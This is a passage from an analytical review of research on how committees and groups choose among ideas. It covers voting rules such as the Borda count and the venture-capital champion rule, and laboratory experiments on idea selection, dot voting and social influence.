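An organisation can also delegate each project to the judge who knows most about it. This worked best of all when the judges' expertise was spread widely enough, with the outer two roughly 2 points or more from the centre. But the organisation has to know who the right judge is, and sending about 13% of the projects to the wrong one removed most of the advantage over the Borda count. Böttcher and Klingebiel think such errors are likely with innovations, which by definition cover new ground. When they moved the projects into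 fields where the judges had less experience, the Borda count beat even perfect delegation over a wider range of committees.

The claim that the Borda count leaves little room for gaming is less convincing. Suppose three of five judges rank three projects A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. With two points for first place, one for second and none for last, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B dishonestly put A last, B wins by 7 points to 6.

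### How the rules treat unfamiliar projects

Böttcher and Klingebiel's model represents the quality of projects but not their originality. All project types are equally common, so no project is unusual compared with the others, and a project's type is unrelated to its quality. But the model includes projects that the judges know little about, as is often the case with original ideas.

Their formulas make it possible to work out a project's chance of funding from its type alone. With three identical judges, the approximate chances are these:

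| Rule | Project in the judges' own field | Project furthest from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval voting | 16% | 6% |
| Averaging | 6% | 15% |

Approval voting favours familiar projects because a good one is certain to get all three votes, while an equally good unfamiliar one may lose a vote because a member misjudges it. Averaging favours unfamiliar projects because their scores vary more and a committee with a tight budget funds only the highest-scoring projects, many of which are overrated. The Borda count should fall between the two, since it limits how much an extreme score can raise or lower a project's ranking.

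None of these judges is prejudiced, and the projects in both columns are equally good on average, so random error alone can tilt a committee towards or away from the familiar, depending on the rule it uses. The result for averaging assumes that judges report their raw impressions. It would weaken or reverse if judges marked down anything they didn't understand, which seems at least as realistic.

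### The champion rule in venture capital

Venture capital firms have protected a lone enthusiast more than a ranking rule would. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed managing partners at 55 of the largest such firms in the United States for *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, an early draft of *Catching outliers*. Of these, 35 answered, and their investment committees averaged about ten members.

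For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of the firms used a pure champion rule, and another 30% let a single champion go ahead unless somebody vetoed the deal. Vetoes seem to be rare, because 90% of the firms said that one enthusiastic partner was enough in practice. At the next stage only 20% had a champion rule, and even fewer did for investments in mature start-ups. The survey shows what large firms report doing but does not establish whether it is profitable.

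The draft opens with an explanation from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. If all the partners score a deal, he says, "you get the mush in the middle", with no big flaws and no great strengths. Malenko and colleagues turned this into a model. A start-up's payoff V is the sum of M separate characteristics:

$$V = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_M$$

Each of the N partners sees one characteristic of a project perfectly, such as its technology, the demand for its product or the quality of its managers, and knows only how the others are usually distributed. The average characteristic is worth zero and investing costs an amount I, so a firm with no information would not invest. The firm invests if at least k partners vote yes, where k = 1 is a champion rule and k = N is unanimity.

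A partner votes yes if the characteristic she sees is better than some cutoff. To set it, she asks what the other votes must have been if hers decides the matter:

$$\hat\theta_k + (k-1)\,E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \hat\theta_k] + (N-k)\,E[\theta \mid \theta \le \hat\theta_k] = I$$

The first term is what she sees when she is exactly at the cutoff. The second and third are the expected contributions of the colleagues who voted yes and of those who voted no. Under a champion rule, her vote decides the outcome only if everyone else has voted no, so what she has seen must be good enough to outweigh their negative views. Under unanimity, her vote decides only if everyone else has voted yes, so she can be lenient.

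The best rule depends on where very large payoffs come from. If characteristics follow a normal distribution, an outstanding total usually comes from several good characteristics. With two standard normal characteristics, a total of 6 made up of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as one made up of 6 and 0. If characteristics are heavy-tailed, an outstanding total usually comes from a single exceptional characteristic. For example, if the chance that a characteristic exceeds x is x to the power of −1.7 for any x above 1, the chance that at least one of two characteristics exceeds 100 is about 8 in 10,000, while the chance that both exceed 50 is less than 2 in a million. Statisticians call this the catastrophe principle because of its use in insurance, where a disastrous year is probably the result of one enormous claim.

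With heavy tails, an outstanding start-up probably has one extraordinary characteristic and many mediocre ones. The partner who sees the extraordinary one votes yes, while her colleagues see nothing special and may vote no. Malenko and colleagues prove that the probability of a champion rule accepting a project approaches 1 as the project's payoff grows without limit, provided the partners between them can see every characteristic. Any rule that requires two or more votes is more likely to reject such a project. However, a champion rule misses projects that are fairly good in every respect, since nobody sees anything remarkable in them. It is still the best rule overall if enough of the total value lies in the extreme successes.

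Returns are heavy-tailed, as the argument requires. In data on 8,603 financing rounds from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, at least three quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, but the round at the 99th percentile returned 125 times the money invested. From the third major round onwards, the 99th percentile was 20 times. The argument also requires the partners' private impressions to be heavy-tailed, but nobody can observe those.

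The same condition explains why firms might change their voting rule. Outstanding start-ups usually look good in many ways by the time they have customers and revenue, so requiring more support would exclude few of them. Malenko and colleagues kept this conclusion in the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024.

The 2020 draft also gives a numerical example with five partners, 20 characteristics and the tail exponent of 1.7. Each project has a 50% chance of failing however good it looks. For a fund that makes 25 investments, the chance that at least one returns ten times the money or more is 55.7% under a champion rule, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. If returns are discounted for the years of waiting, the draft's figures for single investments imply chances of about 26%, 7% and 5%.

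These gaps are probably too wide. Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that assuming partners form independent impressions exaggerates the champion rule's advantage, since real colleagues read the same documents and meet the same founders. Even under the champion rule, the five partners in the example see only five of the 20 characteristics, so three quarters of the most extreme successes owe their value to something that none of them can see.

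This model does not include originality either. The start-ups that a champion rule rescues are lopsided, with one great strength and several weaknesses. A company with a conventional product and a brilliant sales team could be lopsided, and a highly original idea could be moderately good on every count, so that a champion rule would not help it.

### What a champion costs

A small example shows the trade-off. Five judges vote on three kinds of project. A divisive project has one certain supporter, and each of the other four judges says yes with probability 0.2. Each judge likes a solid project with probability 0.6 and a dud with probability 0.1. If the votes are independent, the chances of passing are:

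| Yes votes needed | Divisive project | Solid project | Dud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (champion rule) | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 91% | 8% |
| 3 (majority rule) | 18% | 68% | 0.9% |

Suppose the divisive projects are the great successes, and there are 49 duds for each of them. Moving from majority rule to a champion rule funds an additional 82% of the successes, but also an additional 40% of the duds. The change is worthwhile only if one success earns more than about 24 times what a dud loses. A new brand of biscuit is unlikely to reach that ratio, though the best seed investments far exceed it.

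A budget changes the result. Suppose a committee can fund ten projects from a pool of two divisive ones and 98 duds. Under the champion rule, about 42 projects pass, and if the committee draws lots among them, each divisive project has about a 24% chance of funding. Under majority rule, each divisive project's chance is 18%, and most of the money stays unspent. Requiring two votes is much better than either rule, because about nine projects pass and each divisive one has roughly a 55% chance of funding.

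Malenko and colleagues' numerical example avoids this congestion because its partners are extremely strict. The champion rule accepts 1% of all projects, which means each of the five partners says yes to only about one in 500. A firm whose partners each liked one dud in ten could not run a champion rule this selectively.

### Votes change with the threshold

In the table, each judge behaves the same way under every rule, but people become more cautious when a single vote is enough to back a project. In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, Piezunka and Schilke ran ten experiments in which participants played partners in a venture capital firm. Participants read short profiles of nine start-ups, adapted from real graduates of the accelerator Y Combinator, and voted on each. Five of the real companies had failed and four had grown steadily.

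The first experiment involved 140 MBA students in teams of three to five. When one yes vote committed the team to investing, students supported an average of 2.86 of the nine start-ups. When it took two votes, they supported 3.89. Another experiment, with 351 people from an online seminar, added a threshold of three:

| Yes votes needed | Average number of start-ups supported, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
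| 1 | 3.74 |
| 2 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 4.65 |

The pattern persisted when participants could abstain and when the rule specified how many "no" votes would block an investment. Discussion before the vote weakened it considerably.

The students' averages give a rough idea of how much this caution matters. If votes were independent and all nine start-ups equally attractive, a team of five would fund about 85% of them under the one-vote rule and 72% under the two-vote rule. If the students had voted under the two-vote rule as they did under the one-vote rule, the team would have funded only 51%. By changing how they voted, the students removed more than half the expected difference between the rules.

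Piezunka and Schilke also looked at the decisions of 50 whole teams and found no statistically significant difference in the number of investments between thresholds of one and two. They take this as a warning that a new rule may not have the intended effect, as Draper Fisher Jurvetson found when it let one partner's vote trigger an investment. But the p-value was 0.09, and 50 teams are too few to establish that the two effects cancel out.

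To find out why people adjust, Piezunka and Schilke asked some participants to write about a situation in which the team had invested only because of their vote. They had to consider how many others must have voted yes and what that suggested about the start-up. These participants then supported an average of 3.45 start-ups, compared with 3.84 among people who wrote about an unrelated topic. Malenko and colleagues assume that partners reason in this way when they derive the partners' cutoff, so the experiments support their model in this respect.

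An unusual project's chances depend largely on whether the person who understands it becomes more cautious too. In the last experiment, 99 executive MBA students had exclusive information about five of the start-ups and lacked information that teammates had about the other four. The threshold strongly affected their votes on the four they knew less about, but had no detectable effect on their votes on the other five. A lone expert who knows that she is the expert may therefore vote for an odd project just as readily under a champion rule, while her less informed colleagues hold back, which would be close to ideal for catching outliers.

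### Pet projects

These experiments gave participants little reason to be selfish. In the first, the whole team expected to be graded on its joint performance, gaining two points for each success it funded and losing one for each failure. A real partner may want a deal for the sake of her reputation, or may trust her own field more than other people's.

Malenko and colleagues extend their model to such partners by adding α, the weight each partner gives to the characteristic she sees. If α is 1, everyone wants the best investment for the firm. If α equals the number of partners, each cares only about her own characteristic and votes yes whenever it exceeds her share of the cost, I/N, however many votes the firm requires. Partners then no longer vote with the caution that made the champion rule workable, so under that rule any one of them can push through a pet project.

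If the conflict is severe enough, the losses on pet projects outweigh the gains from outliers, and a more conventional rule is better. Malenko and colleagues offer this as a reason large companies don't seem to use champion rules for research and development. It is a plausible guess, but they surveyed only venture capital firms. A company might also avoid the rule because its projects have less extreme payoffs.

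### Blame and persuasion

Conversely, people who dislike being blamed may vote against a promising project to protect themselves. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, published by the research network CESifo, models experts who decide whether to approve an innovation for society. Each expert wants the committee to decide correctly but loses standing after voting for an innovation that turns out badly. The paper's example is a US Food and Drug Administration committee whose members vote for a drug that later kills some users.

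Under the standard voting model, this fear doesn't stop large committees from making good use of their members' information unless the loss of standing is too great. Members of large committees do have less reason to risk blame, because each vote is less likely to change the outcome but the blame for a failure is just as great. If every member is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote decides a simple majority 38% of the time in a committee of five, but only 8% of the time in a committee of 101. Large committees may still decide well partly because supporters of a bad drug are embarrassed only if it is approved, so a committee that usually rejects bad drugs protects them from blame.

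Blame of this kind should hurt original proposals in particular, because people who vote for an innovation that fails can be identified, while those who would have benefited from a rejected one don't know to complain. A champion rule makes this worse for the one supporter, who cannot share the responsibility with a majority.

The voting rule may affect how much a committee knows. In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, Akkar (2025) studies a committee that can gather costly information and also hears from a lobbyist who wants a policy to pass. He proves that the committee should let its most demanding member decide alone. Under any other voting rule, the committee is less likely to pass a good policy and more likely to pass a bad one, and its members bear higher costs.

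This is nearly the reverse of a champion rule, under which a project needs the support of only the judge who is easiest to convince. A founder asking for money is like a lobbyist, and might produce better evidence for judges who are harder to convince. Malenko and colleagues considered an older argument along these lines, in which informed experts can hide evidence but can't lie about it. They rejected it for venture capital because founders will reveal all the good news and hide the bad whatever the voting rule. That reasoning works if the evidence already exists, but a demanding judge may be worth having if founders can run another trial.

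### A champion rule on real scores

Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, tested rules for combining judges' scores on the records of a large American start-up accelerator run by a venture capital firm. They used three years of applications from more than 7,000 start-ups and over 18,500 scores from individual judges to work out how the fund would have done if it had combined the scores differently.

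Rules that required some consensus picked better start-ups on average. Champion rules produced much more variable results and may have been better at finding the very best companies. This is roughly what Malenko and colleagues' argument predicts. However, three years of applications can contain only a few extraordinary successes, so Fitzgerald and Ray are right to be cautious about whether champion rules are better at finding them.

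They also found that enthusiasm isn't always a sign of private knowledge. At the first stage, judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or school scored the same start-up 8 to 11% higher than other judges did, and their scores predicted the company's performance less well. A champion rule lets such a judge invest alone. The bias appeared mainly when judges worked separately and was weaker when they interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring. Joint interviews also led to better choices, apparently because the judges asked more about users and revenue.

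If the accelerator had screened applicants by the lowest score any judge gave them, almost half of the companies it eventually backed might never have reached the first interview.

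## Laboratory experiments on how groups pick from their own ideas

In a laboratory, researchers can measure what judges like and how often they are wrong, which people who model committees have to assume. They ask people for ideas, let them choose the best ones, and score every idea, including those that nobody chose. But nobody carries the ideas out, so researchers can only compare a group's opinion of an idea with somebody else's.

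### Choices close to chance

In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) tested whether groups that produce more ideas also choose better ones. They put 138 students into groups of three and asked them for ways to improve teaching in the psychology department, the same task that produced the hypnosis idea. They dropped four groups in which someone hadn't followed the instructions, which left 42. Rietzschel's thesis describes the experiment in full.

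Each interactive group agreed on its four best ideas and ranked them. Members of the nominal groups also chose alone, each ranking the best four ideas from a private list. The researchers compared the top three ideas of each interactive group with the first choices of the three members of each nominal group. In the table, a "good" idea is one that scored above average on both five-point scales.

| Average per group | Nominal groups | Interactive groups |
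| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas produced | 57 | 27 |
| Good ideas produced | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of chosen ideas | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of chosen ideas | 3.85 | 3.77 |

The nominal groups had twice as many ideas as the interactive groups and three times as many good ones, but they chose no better. The chosen ideas did not differ reliably from the pool's average in either kind of group. The interactive groups came closest, with choices 0.15 points more original than their pools and a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points.

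The ideas the groups chose scored about the same as ideas picked at random would have. A strong preference for conventional ideas should have made the chosen ideas less original, on average, than the full pool, and that didn't happen.

A mild preference for unoriginal ideas could have gone unnoticed, though, because the originality scores were already close to the minimum. The average was about 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least half of the ideas must have had the lowest possible score. Even a group that chose only the least original ideas could have lowered its average by only about half a point.

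The students had reasons for their choices even where scores were near chance, but those reasons had little to do with either scale. In the video recordings, many discussions were about specific complaints about teachers and classes. Groups often leafed quickly through their ideas until somebody said one was very good, then discussed whether to select it. An idea that nobody spoke up for probably got no discussion.

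Members of interactive groups were more satisfied with the chosen ideas than members of nominal groups (7.4 versus 6.6 out of 9), although the two sets of ideas scored about the same.

### Does a richer pool help?

These results are evidence against Osborn's belief that longer lists are better. Across the 42 groups, the number of good ideas in the pool was almost uncorrelated with the originality of the chosen ideas (correlation 0.02). The pool's average originality was a better predictor (correlation 0.32). Choosing ideas at random would produce the same pattern, because the average originality of a random draw depends on the pool's average originality and not on its size.

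Some nominal groups could divide an hour as they liked between generating ideas and choosing among them. They produced 68 ideas, while groups limited to half an hour for each task produced 46. The groups that divided their own time had about 50% more good ideas but chose no better.

The comparison between nominal and interactive groups is weaker than it looks because no member of a nominal group saw the group's larger, combined pool of ideas. Each member chose from a private list of about 20 ideas, while an interactive group chose from about 27. Rietzschel acknowledges the problem but doubts that pooling the lists would have helped people who couldn't pick out the good ideas on their own.

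He also describes two experiments, with different results, in which people did see the whole pool. Putman and Paulus had groups of three produce ideas either together or alone. Those who had worked alone then met, and every group chose the five best ideas from its combined list. The people who had started alone had more original ideas to choose from, and the five they chose were more original too. Measured against the best five available, however, the two kinds of group chose equally well, so the difference in originality came from the richer pool rather than better judgment.

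Faure's experiment added a step in which each participant picked five favourites from the group's whole list before the group met to choose three ideas from those favourites. Nominal groups again had more ideas and more original ones, but this time their final choices were no better than those of the interactive groups.

The extra step may explain the disagreement, because if people's favourites tend to be practical, they would have dropped many of the original ideas before the group met. The measures also differ. Faure counted each idea as original or not, while Putman and Paulus also had a rater score each one on a five-point scale, which can register smaller improvements. With only two such experiments, it's hard to say more than that a richer pool of ideas sometimes helps.

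### What people mean by the best idea

The students in the 2006 experiment knew the study was about creativity, but nobody had told them to choose for originality. To see whether that mattered, Rietzschel gave 30 other students lists of ideas from the same experiment and asked them to pick the four best. He told half of them to judge by originality and feasibility. The rest, who had no such instructions, reported relying far more on feasibility (3.6 out of 5) than on originality (1.7). The instructions raised reported reliance on originality to 3.8, but the ideas those students chose were no more original than the other group's.

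People may overlook good ideas because a long list is tiring to read, so Rietzschel tested whether shortening the list first would help. Fifty-five students each produced ideas alone and chose one. Some first ticked the ideas worth considering, others first crossed out those that weren't, and the rest chose straight from their full list. Crossing out left about ten ideas and ticking only six, but the quality of the final choices didn't differ reliably between the three procedures. Telling students to look for ideas that were both original and feasible made no difference either.

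He then suspected that the double instruction was the problem, because people may think an idea can't meet both parts of it. In the next experiment, he had 85 students choose four ideas from a fixed list of 50, asking some for the "best" ideas and others for the "most creative" ones.

| | Originality | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 50 ideas | 2.18 | 2.94 |
| Chosen as the best | 1.96 | 3.00 |
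| Chosen as the most creative | 2.78 | 2.79 |

Students who looked for the best ideas chose less original ones than a random draw would have given them, so the near-chance result of 2006 doesn't hold everywhere. It also didn't hold in an experiment in which 74 pairs of students suggested ways for people to stay healthy. The ideas they chose were less original on average than all the ideas they suggested (1.68 versus 2.04) and slightly more feasible (4.37 versus 4.22). The idea pools in both experiments were more original than those of 2006, so an aversion to originality was easier to detect.

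The experiment with 50 ideas also helps to separate taste from error in the students' choices. The students scored every idea for originality, and their average scores agreed closely with those of trained raters (a correlation of 0.87), so they could evidently recognize original ideas. When they tried to choose the best ideas, they said they were also trying to choose feasible and desirable ones, and the harder they looked for originality, the less they looked for feasibility. Their choices therefore seem to reflect mostly taste.

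The agreement is between averages, however. The errors of 85 people can cancel out, so a high correlation doesn't show that a single student, or a group of three, would judge originality well. A group that wants to find its most original ideas therefore has a reason to average everyone's originality scores rather than rely on one person's impression.

Asking students to choose creative ideas clearly made their choices more original, although the choices were probably still well short of the four most original ideas, since the list covered the whole range of the originality scale. These students were also less satisfied with their choices (3.8 out of 5) than those who chose the best ideas (4.3). Rietzschel and his colleagues reported in a 2010 paper that instructions to choose creative or original ideas also lowered the rated effectiveness of the chosen ideas. Effectiveness is closer to value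 than feasibility is, so the students' reluctance to choose creative ideas may have been partly justified. However, these ratings are predictions, since nobody tried the ideas.

Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe's *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* reports attempts to make the pool of ideas more creative on average instead of larger. In an experiment of this kind described in the thesis, 102 students worked alone and each chose one idea. Some had the broad topic of teaching in the department, and others had only its lectures. The narrower topic raised the average originality of the students' ideas from 2.18 to 2.33 but had no reliable effect on the originality of the ideas they chose.

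Instructions had more effect. Students told to produce and choose original ideas picked ones that scored 2.64 for originality, well above their own average of 2.31. Those told to draw on their experience as students picked ideas that scored 2.12, about the same as their average. The first group's choices were not significantly less feasible, so choosing more original ideas doesn't always mean choosing less practical ones.

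All of these students chose alone, and a group may respond differently. Li and Baas (2020), in *Group idea generation and selection*, told three-person groups to focus on either originality or feasibility. Across 78 groups, the instruction did not change the quality of the ideas the groups produced or selected. Rewards for competing with other members made no difference either. A manager who opens a meeting by asking for the most original ideas may therefore achieve less than the experiments on individuals suggest.

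### Aversion to uncertainty

People might favour feasible ideas because they care about feasibility, or because original ideas make them uneasy. In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012) looked for unease that people might not admit to, using the implicit association test. The test measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key on the keyboard. Someone has an implicit preference for practicality if they sort faster when pleasant words share a key with words such as "practical" than when they share one with words such as "novel".

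In one experiment, researchers made some participants feel uncertain by telling them that a random draw would decide whether they received extra money. These participants showed an implicit bias against creativity, even though they expressed positive views of it when asked directly. In another experiment, people with a stronger implicit bias rated an idea for a running shoe that used nanotechnology to cool the foot as less creative. If this finding is right, the bias makes original ideas harder to recognise as well as less appealing.

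The test compares creativity with practicality, so it can't separate a dislike of one from a liking for the other. Rietzschel likewise says his own results could equally reflect a bias in favour of feasibility. Rating one shoe with no stake in it is also quite different from deciding as a group what to fund. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, list an implicit bias against original ideas among the human obstacles to innovation and attribute it partly to a dislike of uncertainty, but they don't test it.

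In a field experiment in Dutch primary schools, children chose different ideas when they expected to carry them out. Van Broekhoven, Belfi and Borghans (2022), in *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection*, gave 403 children aged 10 to 13 a list of 20 ways to improve a toy elephant, such as making it bigger or making it spit fire. All the children had to pick the most original ideas. A random half expected to build their choices out of materials such as paper, string and drinking straws, while the other half expected to build a toy for monkeys.

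The children who expected to build the fire-breathing elephant out of straws preferred more feasible ideas at the expense of original ones. That was sensible, although the instructions didn't ask for it. Most participants in laboratory experiments are not affected by the ideas they choose, but real committees are, so the experiments may understate how strongly committees favour feasible ideas.

Thinking about an idea more abstractly might have the opposite effect. In *The Role of Abstraction*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a questionnaire to divide 130 adolescents aged 16 to 18 into more and less abstract thinkers. An abstract thinker might describe two boys throwing a ball as children having fun, while a concrete thinker might describe the throwing and catching. The participants then had ten seconds to choose the more creative idea in each pair shown on a screen. Some ideas were new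 uses for a paper cup, and others were advice for a person in emotional distress.

The more abstract thinkers chose more creative ideas. Another difference between the two groups, such as intelligence, could explain this, but in a second study Li and colleagues prompted participants to think abstractly or concretely, and the abstract group again chose ideas that scored higher for creativity. In both studies, participants chose less novel ideas for the emotional problem than for the paper cup. Perhaps they were unwilling to risk hurting someone, even in an imaginary situation.

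Whether people choose by intuition or deliberation may also matter. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020) describes two experiments that compared these approaches. People who relied on intuition chose ideas that were more original than the pool's average, but people who deliberated did not. The intuitive choices were no more useful than the deliberate ones. Requiring reasons for every choice in a meeting could therefore work against originality, if the result carries over from individuals to groups.

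The mix of people in a group could also affect which ideas it picks, if some kinds of people avoid novelty more than others. *Which Idea to Pursue?* (Jin and Chua, 2024) examines such differences between men and women. The 2006 experiment used single-sex groups, and 34 of the original 46 were all women, so any such difference would affect how far its results apply to men or to mixed groups.

### Picking products that people would buy

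None of Rietzschel's scales measures value, which is what most companies care about. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) came closer to measuring it. The participants were 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania, who worked in groups of four to propose sports products and household goods for the student market. Each student took part in two kinds of session. In one, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, which the researchers call the hybrid structure, the students worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. At the end of each session, the group had five minutes to agree on a ranking of its best five ideas.

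The sessions produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 MBA students scored their business value from 1 to 10, and 88 college students scored how likely they would be to buy each product. Every idea received at least 20 scores for business value and 44 for purchase intent. These scores are only predictions, but they come from many people who had no part in inventing the products. Most brainstorming researchers rely on one or two raters.

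Hybrid groups produced 28 ideas on average, compared with 12 for groups that worked together throughout. The hybrid groups' five best ideas also scored higher for business value, at 6.0 compared with 5.2. But the students lost much of this advantage by failing to pick the better ideas. The business value of the selected ideas didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements, though the hybrid groups kept a small lead in purchase intent.

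The groups that worked together throughout did slightly better than chance:

| Groups that worked together throughout | Business value | Purchase intent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All their ideas | 4.52 | 4.58 |
| The five ideas they selected | 4.77 | 4.63 |
| Their five best ideas | 5.18 | 5.30 |

The averages come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between the rows may not mean much. Still, the selected ideas scored much closer to the average than to the best ideas on purchase intent, and somewhat closer on business value.

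Girotra and colleagues also compared the students' rankings with the outside scores. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical orders, were 0.08 and 0.10 for groups that worked together throughout, and 0.16 and 0.18 for the hybrid arrangement. The researchers conclude that people have very little ability to judge their own ideas, whichever way they work.

That conclusion is probably too harsh. The published p-values imply that the figures for the groups that worked together come from about 50 ranked ideas, or roughly five for each of the 11 groups. If so, they measure how well a group ordered its five favourites, not how well it chose them from the rest. A group could pick the right five ideas and still get a correlation of zero. With only 50 ideas, the margin of error is also wide, and the data are compatible with true correlations from about −0.2 to almost 0.4. The difference between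 0.08 and 0.16 is well within that margin, so the evidence that hybrid groups are better judges is weak too.

The students' individual rankings agreed better with the outside scores than the groups' rankings did. Girotra and colleagues suspect that group interaction leads to poor judgments. That would be a reason for groups that vote to collect people's opinions before they talk. But the students had ranked the ideas on their own lists, which presumably included some obviously weak ones. A mixed list is easier to rank than five favourites, so some of the individuals' advantage may come from having an easier task.

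This experiment's results are based on the ideas' value rather than their originality, so they don't show that the groups passed over unusual products. Two graduate students also scored the ideas for novelty, technical feasibility, demand and other qualities. These scores were so closely correlated with one another, and agreed so well with those of the larger panels, that Girotra and colleagues used only the panels' scores. The more novel products in this pool therefore tended to be more valuable, and groups that missed valuable ideas probably missed some novel ones too.

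The pattern is quite different from the conflict between originality and feasibility in several of Rietzschel's experiments. One reason may be that shop customers like a new gadget more than students like a radical change to their courses. Another may be that the researchers discarded every score on which the two graduates differed by more than two points, and people may disagree most about unusual ideas.

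### From choices to votes

Hardly any of the groups in these experiments voted, which is the experiments' main limitation for studying majority selection. Most groups talked until they agreed, and most of the other participants chose alone. The experiments therefore show a good deal about people's tastes and errors, but they rarely compare a majority vote with another way of choosing from the same ideas.

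The 2006 experiment comes closest to testing whether requiring agreement suppresses originality, though it wasn't designed to. An idea from a nominal group needed only one person to rank it first, much as under a champion rule, while an idea from an interactive group needed all three members to agree. The interactive groups' choices scored 1.55 for originality and the nominal groups' scored 1.50, even though the nominal groups' pools of ideas were more original. If requiring agreement strongly suppressed originality, the interactive groups should have chosen much less original ideas. But the two kinds of group chose from different ideas, and reaching agreement through discussion differs from a majority vote because members can change one another's minds and one person can block an idea that the other two like.

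Researchers also cannot infer which idea would win a vote from the average originality of individual choices. Suppose ten people each choose one idea from a pool with an average originality of 2.2. Four choose the same familiar improvement, which scores 1, and the other six choose six different ideas, each scoring 3. Their choices also average 2.2, so a researcher would conclude that they chose at chance level. Under plurality rule, however, the familiar improvement wins with four votes. If the four had agreed on an original idea and the six had scattered their votes among familiar ones, the original idea would have won.

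Anyone with the individual choices from some of these experiments could recount them under several voting rules and see which ideas would have won. The 85 students who each ranked four ideas from the same list of 50 in effect filled in ballots. The adolescents in the study of abstract thinking compared every pair of ten ideas, and the number of comparisons an idea wins is the same as its points in a Borda count.

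## Experiments on ballot formats and on seeing other people's votes

When a group votes on ideas, the ballot format and whether people can see one another's votes can each change which idea wins.

### Stickers on a wall

In dot voting, people usually see each other's votes as they cast their own. Jedrzejewski studied the method in a design class of 109 students, who worked in 16 groups of six or seven. The students spent ten minutes sketching ways to get children to eat vegetables, with each idea on its own sheet. They presented the sketches to their group and taped them to a wall. Each student then received ten identical stickers, and the whole group voted at the wall at the same time, in silence, for the ideas they thought strongest. They could put several stickers on one idea and could vote for their own. A design team would then keep the ideas with the most stickers and drop those with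 none.

Dropping the ideas that received no stickers would have removed about two thirds of the pool, since the typical group had more than a hundred sketches on its wall. Students gave about two of their ten stickers to their own ideas.

To look for imitation, a facilitator in each group noted the first three ideas to receive a sticker. Three weeks later the groups voted again, this time on products for keeping things organised. Each student brought ten sketches and had twelve stickers. In both studies, these first three ideas ended with almost twice as many stickers as the other ideas that received any.

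This looks like a bandwagon, but much of the gap would appear even if nobody paid attention to anybody else's stickers. An idea that ends up with six stickers has six chances of getting an early one, while an idea that ends up with one sticker has a single chance. Suppose the stickers on the finished wall had gone up in random order. If V is the number of stickers on an idea that received any, then the idea with the very first sticker would have an average total of

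$$\frac{E[V^2]}{E[V]}$$

which Jedrzejewski's averages and standard deviations put at about 5.2/1.9, or 2.7, in the first study. The same reasoning gives approximate figures for all three early ideas in both studies:

| Average stickers per idea | First three ideas to get a sticker | Other ideas with stickers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, actual | 3.20 | 1.78 |
| Study 1, random order | 2.7 | 1.8 |
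| Study 2, actual | 3.61 | 1.96 |
| Study 2, random order | 2.9 | 2.0 |

More than half of each gap could therefore arise even if early stickers had no effect on later voters. The rest may come from imitation, or from people putting their first stickers on the ideas they like best, which others probably like too. But the calculation doesn't rule out a larger effect of imitation, because imitation may have raised some of the totals used in it.

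Jedrzejewski acknowledges that the early ideas may have been better, and suggests asking outside judges to rate them. In the second study, half of each student's stickers stood for value and half for creativity, but Jedrzejewski counted them together, so the results don't show whether an early sticker helps a creative idea more than a practical one.

### Songs and planted votes

To separate influence from quality, researchers have to randomize what people see. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. People rated each song they listened to and could then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each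 song. The site divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners, who saw no download counts. The same song's share of downloads varied considerably across the eight worlds, and by more than it did between random halves of the independent group, which indicates that the counts influenced which songs became hits. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

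Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second time, people who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. They attribute this to a stronger social signal, but the top song was also easier to find.

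Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, looked at the effect of position. They asked people to recommend stories from a list of 100 science stories, and found that a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. They measured each story's appeal by the share of people who recommended it when the order was random, and then tried other ways of ordering the list, running two of them twice with different people:

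| Order of the list | Correlation between votes and appeal | Correlation between the two runs, most appealing quarter of stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most recommended first | 0.53 and 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Most recently recommended first | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.81 |

When the most recommended stories came first, the order hardly changed after about 50 people had voted, so a better story lower down had little chance to catch up. The correlation of 0.34 is weak enough to be due to chance. Moving a story to the top whenever somebody recommended it gave more stories a turn there, but visitors saw fewer of the most appealing stories near the top. That matters more to a news site that wants people to come back than to a group that only wants to find its best ideas.

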